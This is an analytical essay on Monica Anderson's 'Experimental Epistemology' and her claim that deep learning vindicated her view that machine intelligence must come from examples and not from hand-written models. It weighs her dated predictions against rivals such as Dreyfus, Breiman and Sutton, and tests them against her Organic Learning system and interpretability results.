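# Monica Anderson's Experimental Epistemology and her claim that deep learning proved her right

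## Who Monica Anderson is and what the essays argue

Monica Anderson is a Swedish-born AI researcher in Silicon Valley who has pursued her own research outside universities since 2001. Her central claim is that machine intelligence has to come from experience with examples, and that programmers cannot supply it by writing rules or deciding in advance which features of a problem matter. Since 2017 she has published this view under the name Experimental Epistemology. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how people acquire it. Anderson thinks a theory of how learning or understanding works can be tested by building it in software and seeing whether the software becomes good at the task. She regards the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, as confirmation that she was right.

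### Career and writings

Anderson spent her first career on the kind of AI she now argues against. Her profile on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, *Monica Anderson*, lists three expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists) that she wrote for the network-equipment maker Cisco to check product configurations. She then worked on language processing at Kanisa, Google, Kosmix and at Sensai, which she co-founded. She began her own research into how a machine might learn a language on 1 January 2001, and the IT History Society dates the founding of her company, Syntience, to 13 April 2004. In *Monica Anderson Biography* she describes the work as entirely self-funded, from income, Google stock options and consulting, though she also mentions a patron of more than five years. She has no academic publications and keeps her algorithm a trade secret, so readers can judge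 her ideas only from her essays, her talks and a demonstration program.

Anderson's writing goes back to a 2007 blog on a site named for "artificial intuition", her term at the time for machine competence that comes from accumulated experience rather than logical inference. Her essay "Reduction Considered Harmful" appeared in *H+ Magazine* some time before February 2012, when Kuszewski (2012) cited it in *I, Robopsychologist, Part 2*. Andrea Kuszewski was a colleague of Anderson's at Syntience, so her account of its system is not independent. She wrote that the system had no dictionary or rules, only the text in front of it, and had to get the meaning of words from their context.

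By early 2017 deep learning had become the dominant approach in AI, and at least one outsider linked it to Anderson. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI* (2017) described deep learning as artificial intuition that people had found by luck, and credited her with recognising that the classical approaches were all but broken. Four months later she started a numbered series of essays. Ghost's *Experimental Epistemology*, a listing on the blogging platform she used, gives the first three as "Why AI Works" (12 June 2017), "Our Greatest Invention" (23 June) and "Two Dirty Words" (26 June). She labels the seventh, "The Red Pill of Machine Learning", the most important.

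Anderson then started a Substack newsletter, *Zeroth Principles of AI*, around 2023. The name is a play on "first principles", because she places epistemology one level below the first level of science. Posts from August 2024 to May 2025 include "AI Laughs At NP-Hardness", "AI Ethics", "LLMs Are Not" and "Beyond Science", subtitled "Holism Will Dominate The 21st Century".

### Rules and examples

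A programmer can get a computer to do a task by writing down how to do it. This works well for checking whether the parts of a Cisco order fit together, because somebody knows the rules and can list them, but badly for recognising a banana in a photograph, because people cannot say how they recognise one. Antikythera's *4 Learning* uses the banana example to explain the alternative. People collect many images, some of bananas and some of other things, and label each with a single bit that records which it is. A neural network then learns to tell them apart without anyone describing a banana.

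The network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Deep learning is this procedure in a network with many layers, where later layers can respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier layers detected.

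A large language model, or LLM, is a big network of this sort trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody has to label the data at this stage, because the text contains the answer. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions. The results surprised people who had spent their careers on neural networks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes one of the field's pioneers, Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that "a threshold was reached". It says that by then ChatGPT could do homework and write essays, rap lyrics and convincing peer reviews of scientific papers.

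Spam filtering is a simple example of the difference between rules and examples, and it is one of the jobs for which Anderson thinks her own system would suffice. Suppose a programmer writes a filter that gives a message 3 points if it contains the word "free", 2 points if the sender is not in the address book, and 2 points if it has more than three exclamation marks. The filter blocks anything with 5 points or more. A new colleague who writes "Free pizza in the kitchen!!!!" scores 7 and is blocked. A fraudster who writes "fr3e" and uses fewer exclamation marks scores 2 and gets through. The programmer can patch this, but the fraudster can then try another spelling, because the filter only detects features that the programmer has already noticed.

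A program can instead learn from several thousand messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate, with no list of telling features. The program cuts each message into short runs of characters and keeps a weight for every run, starting at zero. For each message, it adds up the weights of the runs to get a total *s*, then converts *s* into a probability of spam, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). It compares *p* with the user's mark *y*, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and adds 0.1 × (*y* − *p*) to the weight of every run in the message. At the start, *s* is 0 and *p* is 0.5, so a first spam message raises the weight of each of its runs by 0.05, and a first legitimate message would lower the weight of each of its runs by the same amount. Runs like "the" occur in both sorts of mail, so their weights change little. "Fr3e" occurs only in spam, so its weight rises without anyone telling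 the program about the spelling.

The learned filter is also more likely to classify the pizza message correctly if the collection has enough friendly mail that uses the word "free". If it doesn't, the learned filter will make the same mistake as the hand-written one. This small version can only add up separate clues, while a deep network could also learn that "free" means something different next to "kitchen".

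### The argument of "The Red Pill of Machine Learning"

When Anderson presented the essay to the Northwest AGI Forum, a discussion group, she described its subject as why machine learning works, as opposed to how it works, which she was content to leave to the software manuals. She reproduces the core of it in *Experimental Epistemology*, the introduction to her project. Put in order, and with the connections filled in, the argument goes like this:

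1. Scientists solve problems with models. A model, such as an equation, keeps a few quantities and leaves everything else out.
2. Before anyone can use a model, someone has to choose it. That person starts with a messy real situation and discards what is irrelevant until a usable model remains. Anderson calls this epistemic reduction.
3. Science has no equation for making that choice. People make it from experience.
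4. The same goes for understanding, learning, abstraction and reasoning. Scientists need all of these before they can do any science, so they belong to a level below it.
5. A machine that is to perform the reduction by itself therefore cannot get its method from science. It has to work from experience, as people do.
6. Its answers will sometimes be wrong, because nothing guarantees that what it discarded was irrelevant.

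A falling stone illustrates the early steps. To find how long it takes to drop 20 metres, a physicist keeps the height and the strength of gravity, ignores the stone's colour, the time of day and the air, and gets about two seconds. The same calculation gives a badly wrong answer for a feather. The formula looks equally valid in both cases and doesn't show that air matters for feathers, which the physicist knows from experience with them. The programmer who wrote the spam filter by hand made the same kind of choice in deciding that exclamation marks count and the word "kitchen" doesn't.

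Statisticians do have formal criteria for choosing between models, which reward a good fit to the data and penalise needless complexity, but I don't think this weakens Anderson's argument much.

Those criteria rank candidates that somebody has already written down, but she asks where the candidates come from. A similar reply applies to the formula in the learned spam filter, which is an equation but only determines how to change a weight after an error. It has no term for what makes a message spam.

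Anderson's argument is weaker when it moves from "science has no equation for this" to "this lies below science". People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone could explain fermentation. Engineers can build a machine that learns without first having a theory of learning, which is a strong point in Anderson's favour, but such a theory could still turn up later.

Anderson wants machines to do "reduction", which means discarding what is irrelevant, as every intelligence must. She objects to programmers doing it for them, although the title of the *H+ Magazine* essay makes reduction itself sound harmful. According to the IT History Society entry, the biggest problem in AI is reduction, or getting from a low-level description, such as a picture or the text of a book, to a high-level understanding of what it depicts. The entry credits deep networks with showing that a machine can do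 this unaided.

"Model-free" is also easy to misread. Anderson's model-free methods do produce models, but the system forms them from examples and the programmer supplies none. (In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the same term describes a program that learns what to do without learning to predict its surroundings. That usage is unrelated.)

She divides all problem solving the same way. Reductionist methods use an explicit simplified model, while holistic methods draw on experience of whole situations instead. The Futurists' *Holistic Principles and AI* (2023), the summary of a podcast interview, pairs this division with one between complicated and complex problems. As that distinction is usually drawn, a jet engine is complicated because it has thousands of parts that engineers can study separately. A conversation is complex because the meaning of each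 remark depends on the others, so leaving something out can change the answer. Kuszewski's everyday example of a holistic method is standing up and walking across a room, which people do easily as long as they don't try to direct every muscle.

### Maxims as design hints

Anderson also offers a few maxims and suggests that AI designers read each one as a hint about implementation. One is "All intelligences are fallible," which for a designer means measuring how often the system's judgements are wrong instead of trying to prove them correct. Hand-written rules don't remove the problem, since a program can follow its rules perfectly and still block the pizza message because the programmer chose the wrong features.

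Anderson also argues that one cannot reason about what one does not understand. In her profile, she writes that early AI researchers mistook reasoning for the whole of intelligence because it is slow, sequential and open to introspection. She describes understanding as fast and unconscious, and says it must come first because it gives the terms used in reasoning something to refer to. She cites Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for a similar division. She also claims that understanding accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the brain's activity, but she gives no source for the figure and her argument doesn't need it. Her practical advice is to build the part of an AI system that recognises and interprets before the part that infers.

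Anderson takes the maxim "You can only learn that which you already almost know" from Patrick Winston of MIT. It suggests feeding a system new material close to what it has already mastered. A related maxim is that a system can only detect novelty if it recognises everything familiar. She applies the proverb about being known by the company you keep to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Training gives similar lists to words that occur in similar surroundings, so "Tuesday" ends up near "Thursday" without anyone entering the days of the week.

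The most ambitious maxim generalizes Darwin's account of evolution, tracing all useful novelty to variation and selection. Anderson uses it to explain why genetic algorithms work. These algorithms make random changes to a population of candidate solutions, keep the best and repeat. The maxim fits deep learning less well, because the standard training procedure calculates which way to move each weight instead of trying random changes and keeping the ones that work. Anderson lists this difference among the contrasts between commercial LLMs and her own system, Organic Learning.

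She says that researchers can already measure the effects of these principles on a system's competence. This is clearly true of embeddings, since researchers can train one model with them and one without, then compare the two. It is harder to see what result, other than a machine that never errs, would count against "All intelligences are fallible". Testing the maxim about reasoning and understanding would require a measure of understanding that is separate from successful reasoning. Otherwise, no experiment could find one without the other.

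### Two meanings of "experimental epistemology"

Anderson borrowed the name of her project from philosophers, and she opens her introduction by quoting one of them, James Beebe of the University at Buffalo. In his own *Experimental Epistemology*, Beebe uses the phrase for work that applies the experimental methods of cognitive science, often questionnaires in practice, to philosophers' debates about knowledge.

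The founding study, by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich in 2001, is typical. Participants read about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has had a Buick for years. He doesn't know that thieves have stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but nearly all epistemologists deny that he knows. Among the American students in the study, 74 percent of those of European descent agreed with the philosophers, while 53 percent of those of East Asian descent and 61 percent of those of South Asian descent answered that Bob "really knows". Simon Cullen later found that more Western participants credited Bob with knowledge when the word "really" was left out of the question, 42 percent compared with 26 percent in the original study. A team led by Jennifer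 Nagel found no ethnic differences across a larger set of cases.

Anderson acknowledges this tradition of interviews and psychological tests. She counts machine learning as a newer branch of cognitive science, so she can treat a running program as an experiment in epistemology. This appears to conflict with her slogan that machine learning is not scientific, unless "scientific" means only "working from an explicit model", which seems to be how she uses the word.

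The two kinds of experiment answer different questions, as another of Beebe's cases shows. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, but he does not know this has happened and can give no reason for them. The learned spam filter would be in much the same position if it never made a mistake. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, have grounds for saying that Charles's belief is justified. Most philosophers say he does not know the temperature, and 68 percent of Western participants in the 2001 study agreed. When Cullen asked simply whether Charles knows, 57 percent said yes. An experiment of Anderson's kind would compare Charles's estimates with a thermometer, and they would all be correct whatever the survey results were.

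## What she predicted, who else predicted it, and what she built

Anderson mostly leaves readers to infer that events have proved her right. In her biography, which dates from 2024 or later, she claims 23 years of experience in LLM research and says fewer than ten people can match it. She also thinks she is probably the foremost expert on how twentieth-century AI differs from twenty-first-century AI, and calls the two "close to polar opposites". The 23 years begin with her own project in 2001, so she counts that project as an early part of the work that led to ChatGPT. The title of her first numbered essay, "Why AI Works", presents her theory as the explanation for other people's success.

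There is a good case that Anderson was right to favor machine learning over hand-coded knowledge, even if she couldn't say which kind of learning would win. She had written expert systems by hand for a living and knew their limits from experience. She turned to machine learning more than a decade before the 2012 image-recognition result that won most of the field over to deep learning. When she did, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was still employing people to type in common sense one assertion at a time.

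The 2012 result came from ImageNet, a contest in which programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled images and then had to name the main object in new photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

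The runner-up also learned from the labelled images, but its designers had chosen how pictures were described to it, using hand-made measures of things like edges, while the Toronto network started from the pixels. Neither was a logic program, so the result supports Anderson's complaint about programmers choosing the features more than her complaint about logic. Logic had already lost much of its influence on language research when she started. IBM researchers were building speech recognisers from word statistics in the 1970s, and by 1990 they were training a translation program on the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament.

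### The dated record

Only statements from before the autumn of 2012 can count as forecasts of the breakthrough. These are the 2007 site, the *H+ Magazine* articles and what Anderson and her colleagues said in those years. The 2017 essays and everything on Substack came too late.

Anderson's most basic prediction is that learned systems will beat hand-written knowledge. Her second, stricter prediction is that programmers don't need to supply any model of the subject. The best early evidence for both is Kuszewski's account of Anderson's rule-free system, published on 9 February 2012, less than eight months before the ImageNet result. Kuszewski added that nobody had succeeded with this approach until then. The first prediction came true, and so did the second, at least in the sense that nobody gives an LLM a grammar or a dictionary. An interview description on Podbean states the second prediction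 more strongly, but it is undated, so it can't count as a forecast.

Kuszewski also made a worse guess in her article. She called it reductionist to start from a single neuron and build up, and compared this to designing a highway system around the workings of a car engine. She was criticizing detailed brain simulation, so she wasn't exactly predicting that deep learning would fail. But a reader in early 2012 would hardly have finished the article expecting networks of artificial neurons to succeed.

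The third prediction is that intuition has to come before reasoning. The name of the 2007 site suggests it, and Kuszewski made it explicit in 2012, when she wrote that most AI researchers were working on slow, explicit thinking and that Anderson was working on the fast, unconscious kind. The prediction has held up well for language. LLMs wrote fluent prose for several years before OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems at length, in September 2024. o1 was itself a language model with further training. The prediction fails for narrow formal subjects, since a program called the Logic Theorist was proving theorems in 1956 with little or no intuition.

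Anderson's fourth prediction, that capable systems will be fallible, may be the earliest with a firm date. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, cites her for the suggestion that the world's unpredictability puts an upper limit on any entity's effective intelligence. The source is probably her *H+ Magazine* article of 15 December 2010. LLMs do make mistakes, so she was right about fallibility, but that doesn't establish the much stronger claim that intelligence has an upper limit. Weather forecasters will never be perfect, but they have kept improving for decades, and nothing in her argument puts the limit near the human level.

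A more detailed version of the fourth prediction appeared in February 2017, too late to predict the ImageNet results but almost six years before ChatGPT. In KDnuggets, Carlos Perez gave Anderson's list of what reductionist methods aim for: the best possible answer, all the answers, the same result every time, a result in bounded time, the simplest adequate theory, and an understanding of both the result and how the method reached it. By implication, an intuitive machine must give these up. Deep networks mostly fit, since they guarantee neither the best answer nor a complete set of answers, and a theory with billions of weights is not simple. But a trained image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, and each pass through it takes a fixed number of steps. LLM answers vary mainly because developers set the models to pick randomly among the likelier continuations.

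### Others who said it

Many others had similar ideas, often before Anderson did. Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent, which is close to her maxim. In 1950 he proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, opens a chapter with that passage and links machine learning to the empiricist tradition in philosophy, which traces knowledge to experience.

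The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus probably held the views closest to Anderson's. He attacked rule-based AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, while experts see at once what a situation calls for because it resembles others they have met. They called this intuition and described it as holistic. In 1988 the brothers cautiously welcomed neural networks, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and something like a human body. Anderson did better on this point. She expected a machine to learn to generalise this way from text, and LLMs trained on text have come a very long way towards doing so.

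Neural-network researchers were meanwhile building such machines. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an experiment with two family trees that had the same structure, one English and one Italian. They trained a small network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, such as who was whose aunt, and gave each person an arbitrary code that carried no information about them. After training, some internal units responded to a person's nationality and others to their generation or branch of the family, although the researchers hadn't specified these features. This is what Anderson, who began 15 years later, means by a system forming its own model. Her vocabulary also has a precedent. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that a neural network could serve as the mind's "intuitive processor", separate from the part that consciously follows rules.

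The closest precursor of the LLM appeared almost exactly when she started work. At the end of 2000, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal presented a neural network that predicted the next word of a text and learned an embedding for each word while training. They had the best claim to 23 years of experience with LLMs in 2024.

Leo Breiman made a similar case to statisticians in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). One culture, which he put at 98 percent of statisticians, assumed a model of how nature produced the data and then estimated its parameters. The other treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted new cases well. Breiman thought the first culture had led to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions. Anderson goes further. She wants to explain why the second culture works, and she extends the explanation to all of intelligence.

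In 2009 Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google, where Anderson had worked until 2006, published "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". They argued that for language, simple models with a lot of data do better than elaborate models with less, and advised researchers to learn from the unlabelled text that people already produce. Theirs is the best practical guide of these forecasts to what happened next, because they identified where the knowledge would come from.

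Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) appeared after deep learning had succeeded, so it does not count as a forecast of that success. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found that systems built on researchers' own knowledge repeatedly lost to general methods that could use more computing power. He agrees with Anderson about built-in knowledge. But one of his two general methods is search, which is hardly intuition. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, used search to examine enormous numbers of positions.

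### What the outcome can and cannot favour

A successful prediction doesn't favor Anderson's theory over another that predicted the same outcome equally strongly. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of learned systems overtaking hand-written ones was 0.9 under Anderson's theory, 0.9 under ordinary connectionism, and 0.1 under symbolic AI. Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise from many simple connected units adjusting to examples, while symbolic AI builds on explicit rules and logic. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the outcome under one theory divided by its probability under another. It is 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, for Anderson over symbolic AI, and the same for connectionism over symbolic AI. Between Anderson and connectionism it is 0.9/0.9, or 1 to 1.

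Someone who started by giving each of the three theories a third of the probability should end up with about 47 percent on Anderson, 47 percent on connectionism and 5 percent on symbolic AI. Anderson isn't wrong to cite the outcome as support for her theory, but it supports connectionism equally. Treating the two as rivals is also a little artificial, since she could say that her epistemology explains why connectionism works. Testing whether her epistemology adds anything would require a question on which she and the connectionists expected different answers.

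On her undated Intel DevMesh project page, *Organic Learning*, Anderson predicts that her system of the same name "will replace Deep Learning" in all applications that understand or generate human language. She describes it as about as good as deep learning at learning languages and 100 to 1,000 times faster. The page mentions LSTMs, a type of network that was standard in language work until about 2018, so it probably dates from around then or earlier. The forecast has failed so far, because the language models that took over were deep networks. Anderson writes in her biography that her system would still have a market if ChatGPT's success had not changed what investors will fund.

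She can reply that her theory never depended on Organic Learning. Perez reported in 2017 that she accepted deep learning as another route to artificial intuition. That reply is fair, but it leaves her with only the broad prediction, which she shares with others, including Turing and Halevy.

### How Organic Learning differs from an LLM

Organic Learning starts out empty and adds simple software neurons and connections as it reads, unlike an LLM, which has a fixed number of weights. Once Organic Learning has learned a language, a companion program called UM1 takes a piece of text and returns the set of ID numbers of the neurons that the text activated. Two texts are similar if their sets overlap.

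Anderson measures the overlap by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all distinct members that appear in both sets. Suppose one message activates neurons {1, 2, 3, 4} and another activates {3, 4, 5}. They share two neurons out of five, so the distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If both messages also activated the same 95 other neurons, they would share 97 out of 100 and the distance would fall to 0.03. An LLM represents a word or passage as a point in a space with many dimensions, and developers compare points by the distance or angle between them. The straight-line distance between the two sets, written as rows of ones and zeros, is √3, or about 1.7, with or without the 95 shared neurons.

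Gradient descent, the standard way to train deep networks, depends on slight changes to the weights. Anderson's system uses sets, and a neuron is either in a set or not, so there is no slight change to calculate. She relies instead on selection, which she calls Neural Darwinism, a term from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. He proposed that the brain makes more connections than it needs and that experience determines which survive.

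Selection is slow because it tests weights one at a time. In a network with a million weights, that takes about a million trials, while one backward pass gives the right direction for all of them. This is a large part of why gradient descent prevailed over it. Selection becomes more practical if each text touches only a few neurons, because the system can ignore the rest, but such a program gains little from the graphics processors that deep learning depends on. Perez thought deep learning's one conceptual problem was the need to send error information back through the whole network.

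Organic Learning also reads single characters, while LLMs usually read tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. Reading characters suits a spam filter, since "fr3e" differs from "free" by only one character, but it means processing about four times as many units for an English text. Some deep networks read characters too, so this difference matters less than the one between selection and gradient descent.

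### The test results

Anderson reports that Organic Learning learns enough English syntax in under five minutes on an ordinary Mac laptop to score 100 percent on her own classification test. UM1 then processes almost a million characters per second, or half that on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. She has published the test code and data, so others can check the score against the UM1 server. The system can't hold a conversation. She says she is adapting it to predict tokens as GPT models do but has no publishable results yet, and that her methods for finding synonyms and abstractions are "not quite working yet".

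She describes the test as simple, fair, non-adversarial and "out-of-corpus", meaning that the test sentences did not come from the training text. That last feature means the system didn't just memorise the answers. A perfect score doesn't rule out errors, since a system that is wrong 3 percent of the time would get 100 questions in a row right about one time in twenty. The score also can't show whether Organic Learning is better than other systems that score 100 percent, which on a simple test might include a filter that just adds up weights for short runs of characters.

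The "non-adversarial" condition is more of a problem for the uses she has in mind, filtering spam, hate speech and advertising. A test in which nobody tries to fool the system is weak evidence of how it would perform against people who do.

### Speed, energy and scale

According to the July 2023 podcast notes from The Futurists, Anderson holds that small syntax models outperform large language models. This is plausible for sorting messages on a tight budget, but it doesn't favour her design in particular. In 2016 Armand Joulin and colleagues at Facebook released fastText, a small text classifier trained by gradient descent. It could train on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and it was often about as accurate as deep networks. Organic Learning has no results to compare with those of large language models on writing an essay or answering a follow-up question.

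She also estimates that her syntax learning takes about a millionth of the time and energy needed to train a GPT model, though she concedes that the comparison isn't fair. If anything, she understates the difference in energy. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. A laptop drawing 60 watts for five minutes uses 5 watt-hours, which is less by a factor of more than 200 million. But GPT-3 learned to translate, summarise and answer questions, while the laptop learned to classify sentences.

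Anderson's larger claim is about where the field should go next. According to the notes to a later interview, The Futurists' *Bioplausible Artificial Intelligence*, she discusses where generative AI "went wrong", why adding hardware will not achieve general intelligence, and how to build an AI that uses a million times less energy. Together with "Why AI Works", this amounts to saying that current LLMs succeed for the reason she gave, that they learn from examples, but their makers have built them wastefully.

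She may be right about the waste. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so ways of learning that use far less energy must be physically possible. Her view of hardware has held up less well. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later, with much the same design, and the larger model could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. Today's far more capable models still come from large networks, gradient descent and a lot of computing. This approach has achieved much more than Organic Learning has, though whether it will lead to general intelligence is open to debate.

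Anderson could test her alternative more fairly once it predicts text. A program that gives the next character a probability *p* needs log₂(1/*p*) bits to store it, so a character given a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a character given 1/16 takes four. Better predictors therefore compress text into less space. The Hutter Prize, a contest that began in 2006, rewards people for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia without graphics processors. Anderson could run Organic Learning on the same sample and publish its score without revealing the algorithm.

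## Whether trained networks are model-free, unscientific and intuitive

Anderson counts the success of deep networks in her favour. Her own algorithm is secret, but anyone can examine open networks to test her claims that learned systems are model-free, that machine learning is not scientific, and that machines need intuition before they can use logic.

### Model-free systems and the models inside them

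An unsigned text at the Lifeboat Foundation, worded very much like Anderson's essays, counts equations, superstitions and ordinary computer programs as models made by people. According to the text, the practical appeal of "model-free", or holistic, methods is that programmers who use them no longer have to understand the problem themselves.

Image recognition has moved in this direction since 2012. The Toronto network that won ImageNet that year was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small sets of weights across the whole picture. This built in a little knowledge about images, since a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into patches and fed them to a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. Transformers have much less of this knowledge built in. Trained on 1.3 million images, theirs did slightly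 worse than comparable convolutional networks. When it was trained on 300 million images first, it did as well or better, because the extra examples made up for the missing knowledge.

The Google team still chose the patches, the layers, the training objective and the labelled pictures. Some such choices are unavoidable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a system can't learn without supervision unless it has inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. Both rules fit the data, so a learner's preference for one must come from something other than the data.

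Anderson can reply that these are assumptions about learning in general, and that she objects only to models of the problem domain. This reply works well for transformers, since much the same design handles text, pictures and board games. It is weaker for AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding system DeepMind unveiled in 2020, because its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about the geometry of molecules.

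Whether networks form models of their own is a separate question, and an experiment with the board game Othello gave an unusually clear answer. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any enemy discs they enclose. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million randomly generated games. They gave the network only a list of the squares played in each game, without the rules or a picture of the board.

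On new games, the trained network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained one. Li's team then retrained the network without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, its error rate was still just 0.02 percent, so its accuracy can't have come from memorized games.

The researchers next trained probes, small programs that read the network's internal activity and predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network. Because a network can carry information without using it, the team also altered the internal activity to match a board with one disc changed, and looked at which moves the network treated as legal. On average, its list differed from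 the correct list for the altered board by 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

This meets the demanding test for a representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, because the activity carries the information, the network uses that information, and researchers can make the network misrepresent its input by changing the activity.

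Li's team had also tried simpler, linear probes, which did badly. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that linear probes do very well when trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs" instead of black from white. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, so whose disc it is matters more than its colour. The network had formed different categories from the ones the researchers first looked for, which particularly favours Anderson's view.

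A 2025 follow-up, "What Has a Foundation Model Found?" by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, found that such models can be patchy. The team trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The networks often got discs wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow the same next moves as the real one, so they had often learned only enough about the position to continue the game. The team also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it predicted very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described those answers made little physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

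In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to the thing and supports good predictions. Deep networks often meet this standard, but they usually fall short of scientific understanding because their models don't line up with scientists' symbols, don't explicitly reduce the subject to simpler parts and do little to unify it. Freeborn calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

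So "model-free" is accurate as a claim about programmers, who need to supply far less knowledge of the domain than most people expected. It would be false as a claim about trained networks, but Anderson doesn't make that claim. The Othello result is a bigger problem for her division between reductionist and holistic methods, because the network reduced a list of moves to a simplified board, much as a person would. If learned systems also solve problems with simplified models, then her two classes differ more in who makes the model and how explicit it is than in whether there is one.

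### "Machine Learning is not Scientific"

Anderson puts this slogan at the top of her Substack, and she subtitled her August 2024 post on NP-hardness "Intelligence is fortunately not Scientific". NP-hard problems include finding the shortest route through a thousand towns. No known fast method is guaranteed to find the exact answer to such problems. A machine that only has to make a good guess avoids this difficulty, which is presumably why the post's title describes AI as laughing at NP-hardness. But computer scientists also have theories about good guesses. In 1976 Nicos Christofides proved that a fast method always finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, provided that detours never shorten a trip.

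*Experimental Epistemology* makes the more specific claim that science "has no equations" for learning. There is at least one equation for how well language models learn. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 of them, with up to about 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average error in predicting the next token, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term is the extra error from a finite network, and the third is the extra error from finite text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from the data.

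Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in "Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt", recovered the data from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. Their own estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. These constants give a prediction for two much larger DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took roughly the same amount of computing to train:

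| Model | Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The formula predicts that Chinchilla will perform better than Gopher, despite having only a quarter as many weights, because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring about 67.5 percent on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.

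Anderson can fairly say that this isn't the equation she had in mind. It doesn't explain why a difference of 0.03 in average error should make a difference of seven or eight points on an exam, or which questions the better model will get right. It can't be used to predict whether a network trained on Othello will form a picture of the board. But a law can be scientific without explaining the mechanism. In 1662 Robert Boyle published his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas, long before anyone could derive it from the motion of molecules.

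Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, tests her slogan more directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour and that researchers can extract them. They want an explanation to match the network at every stage of the calculation, because two different procedures can produce the same outputs.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and worked out fairly completely how it did this. It turned each number into angles and combined them using the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. This gives scientists an equation for something a network learned by itself.

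Large language models are much harder to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that researchers know the exact value of every weight and still don't understand the network as a whole, and they call neural networks an example of "the pitfalls of reductionism". They also say that mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research that looks for causal mechanisms, depends on an unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise.

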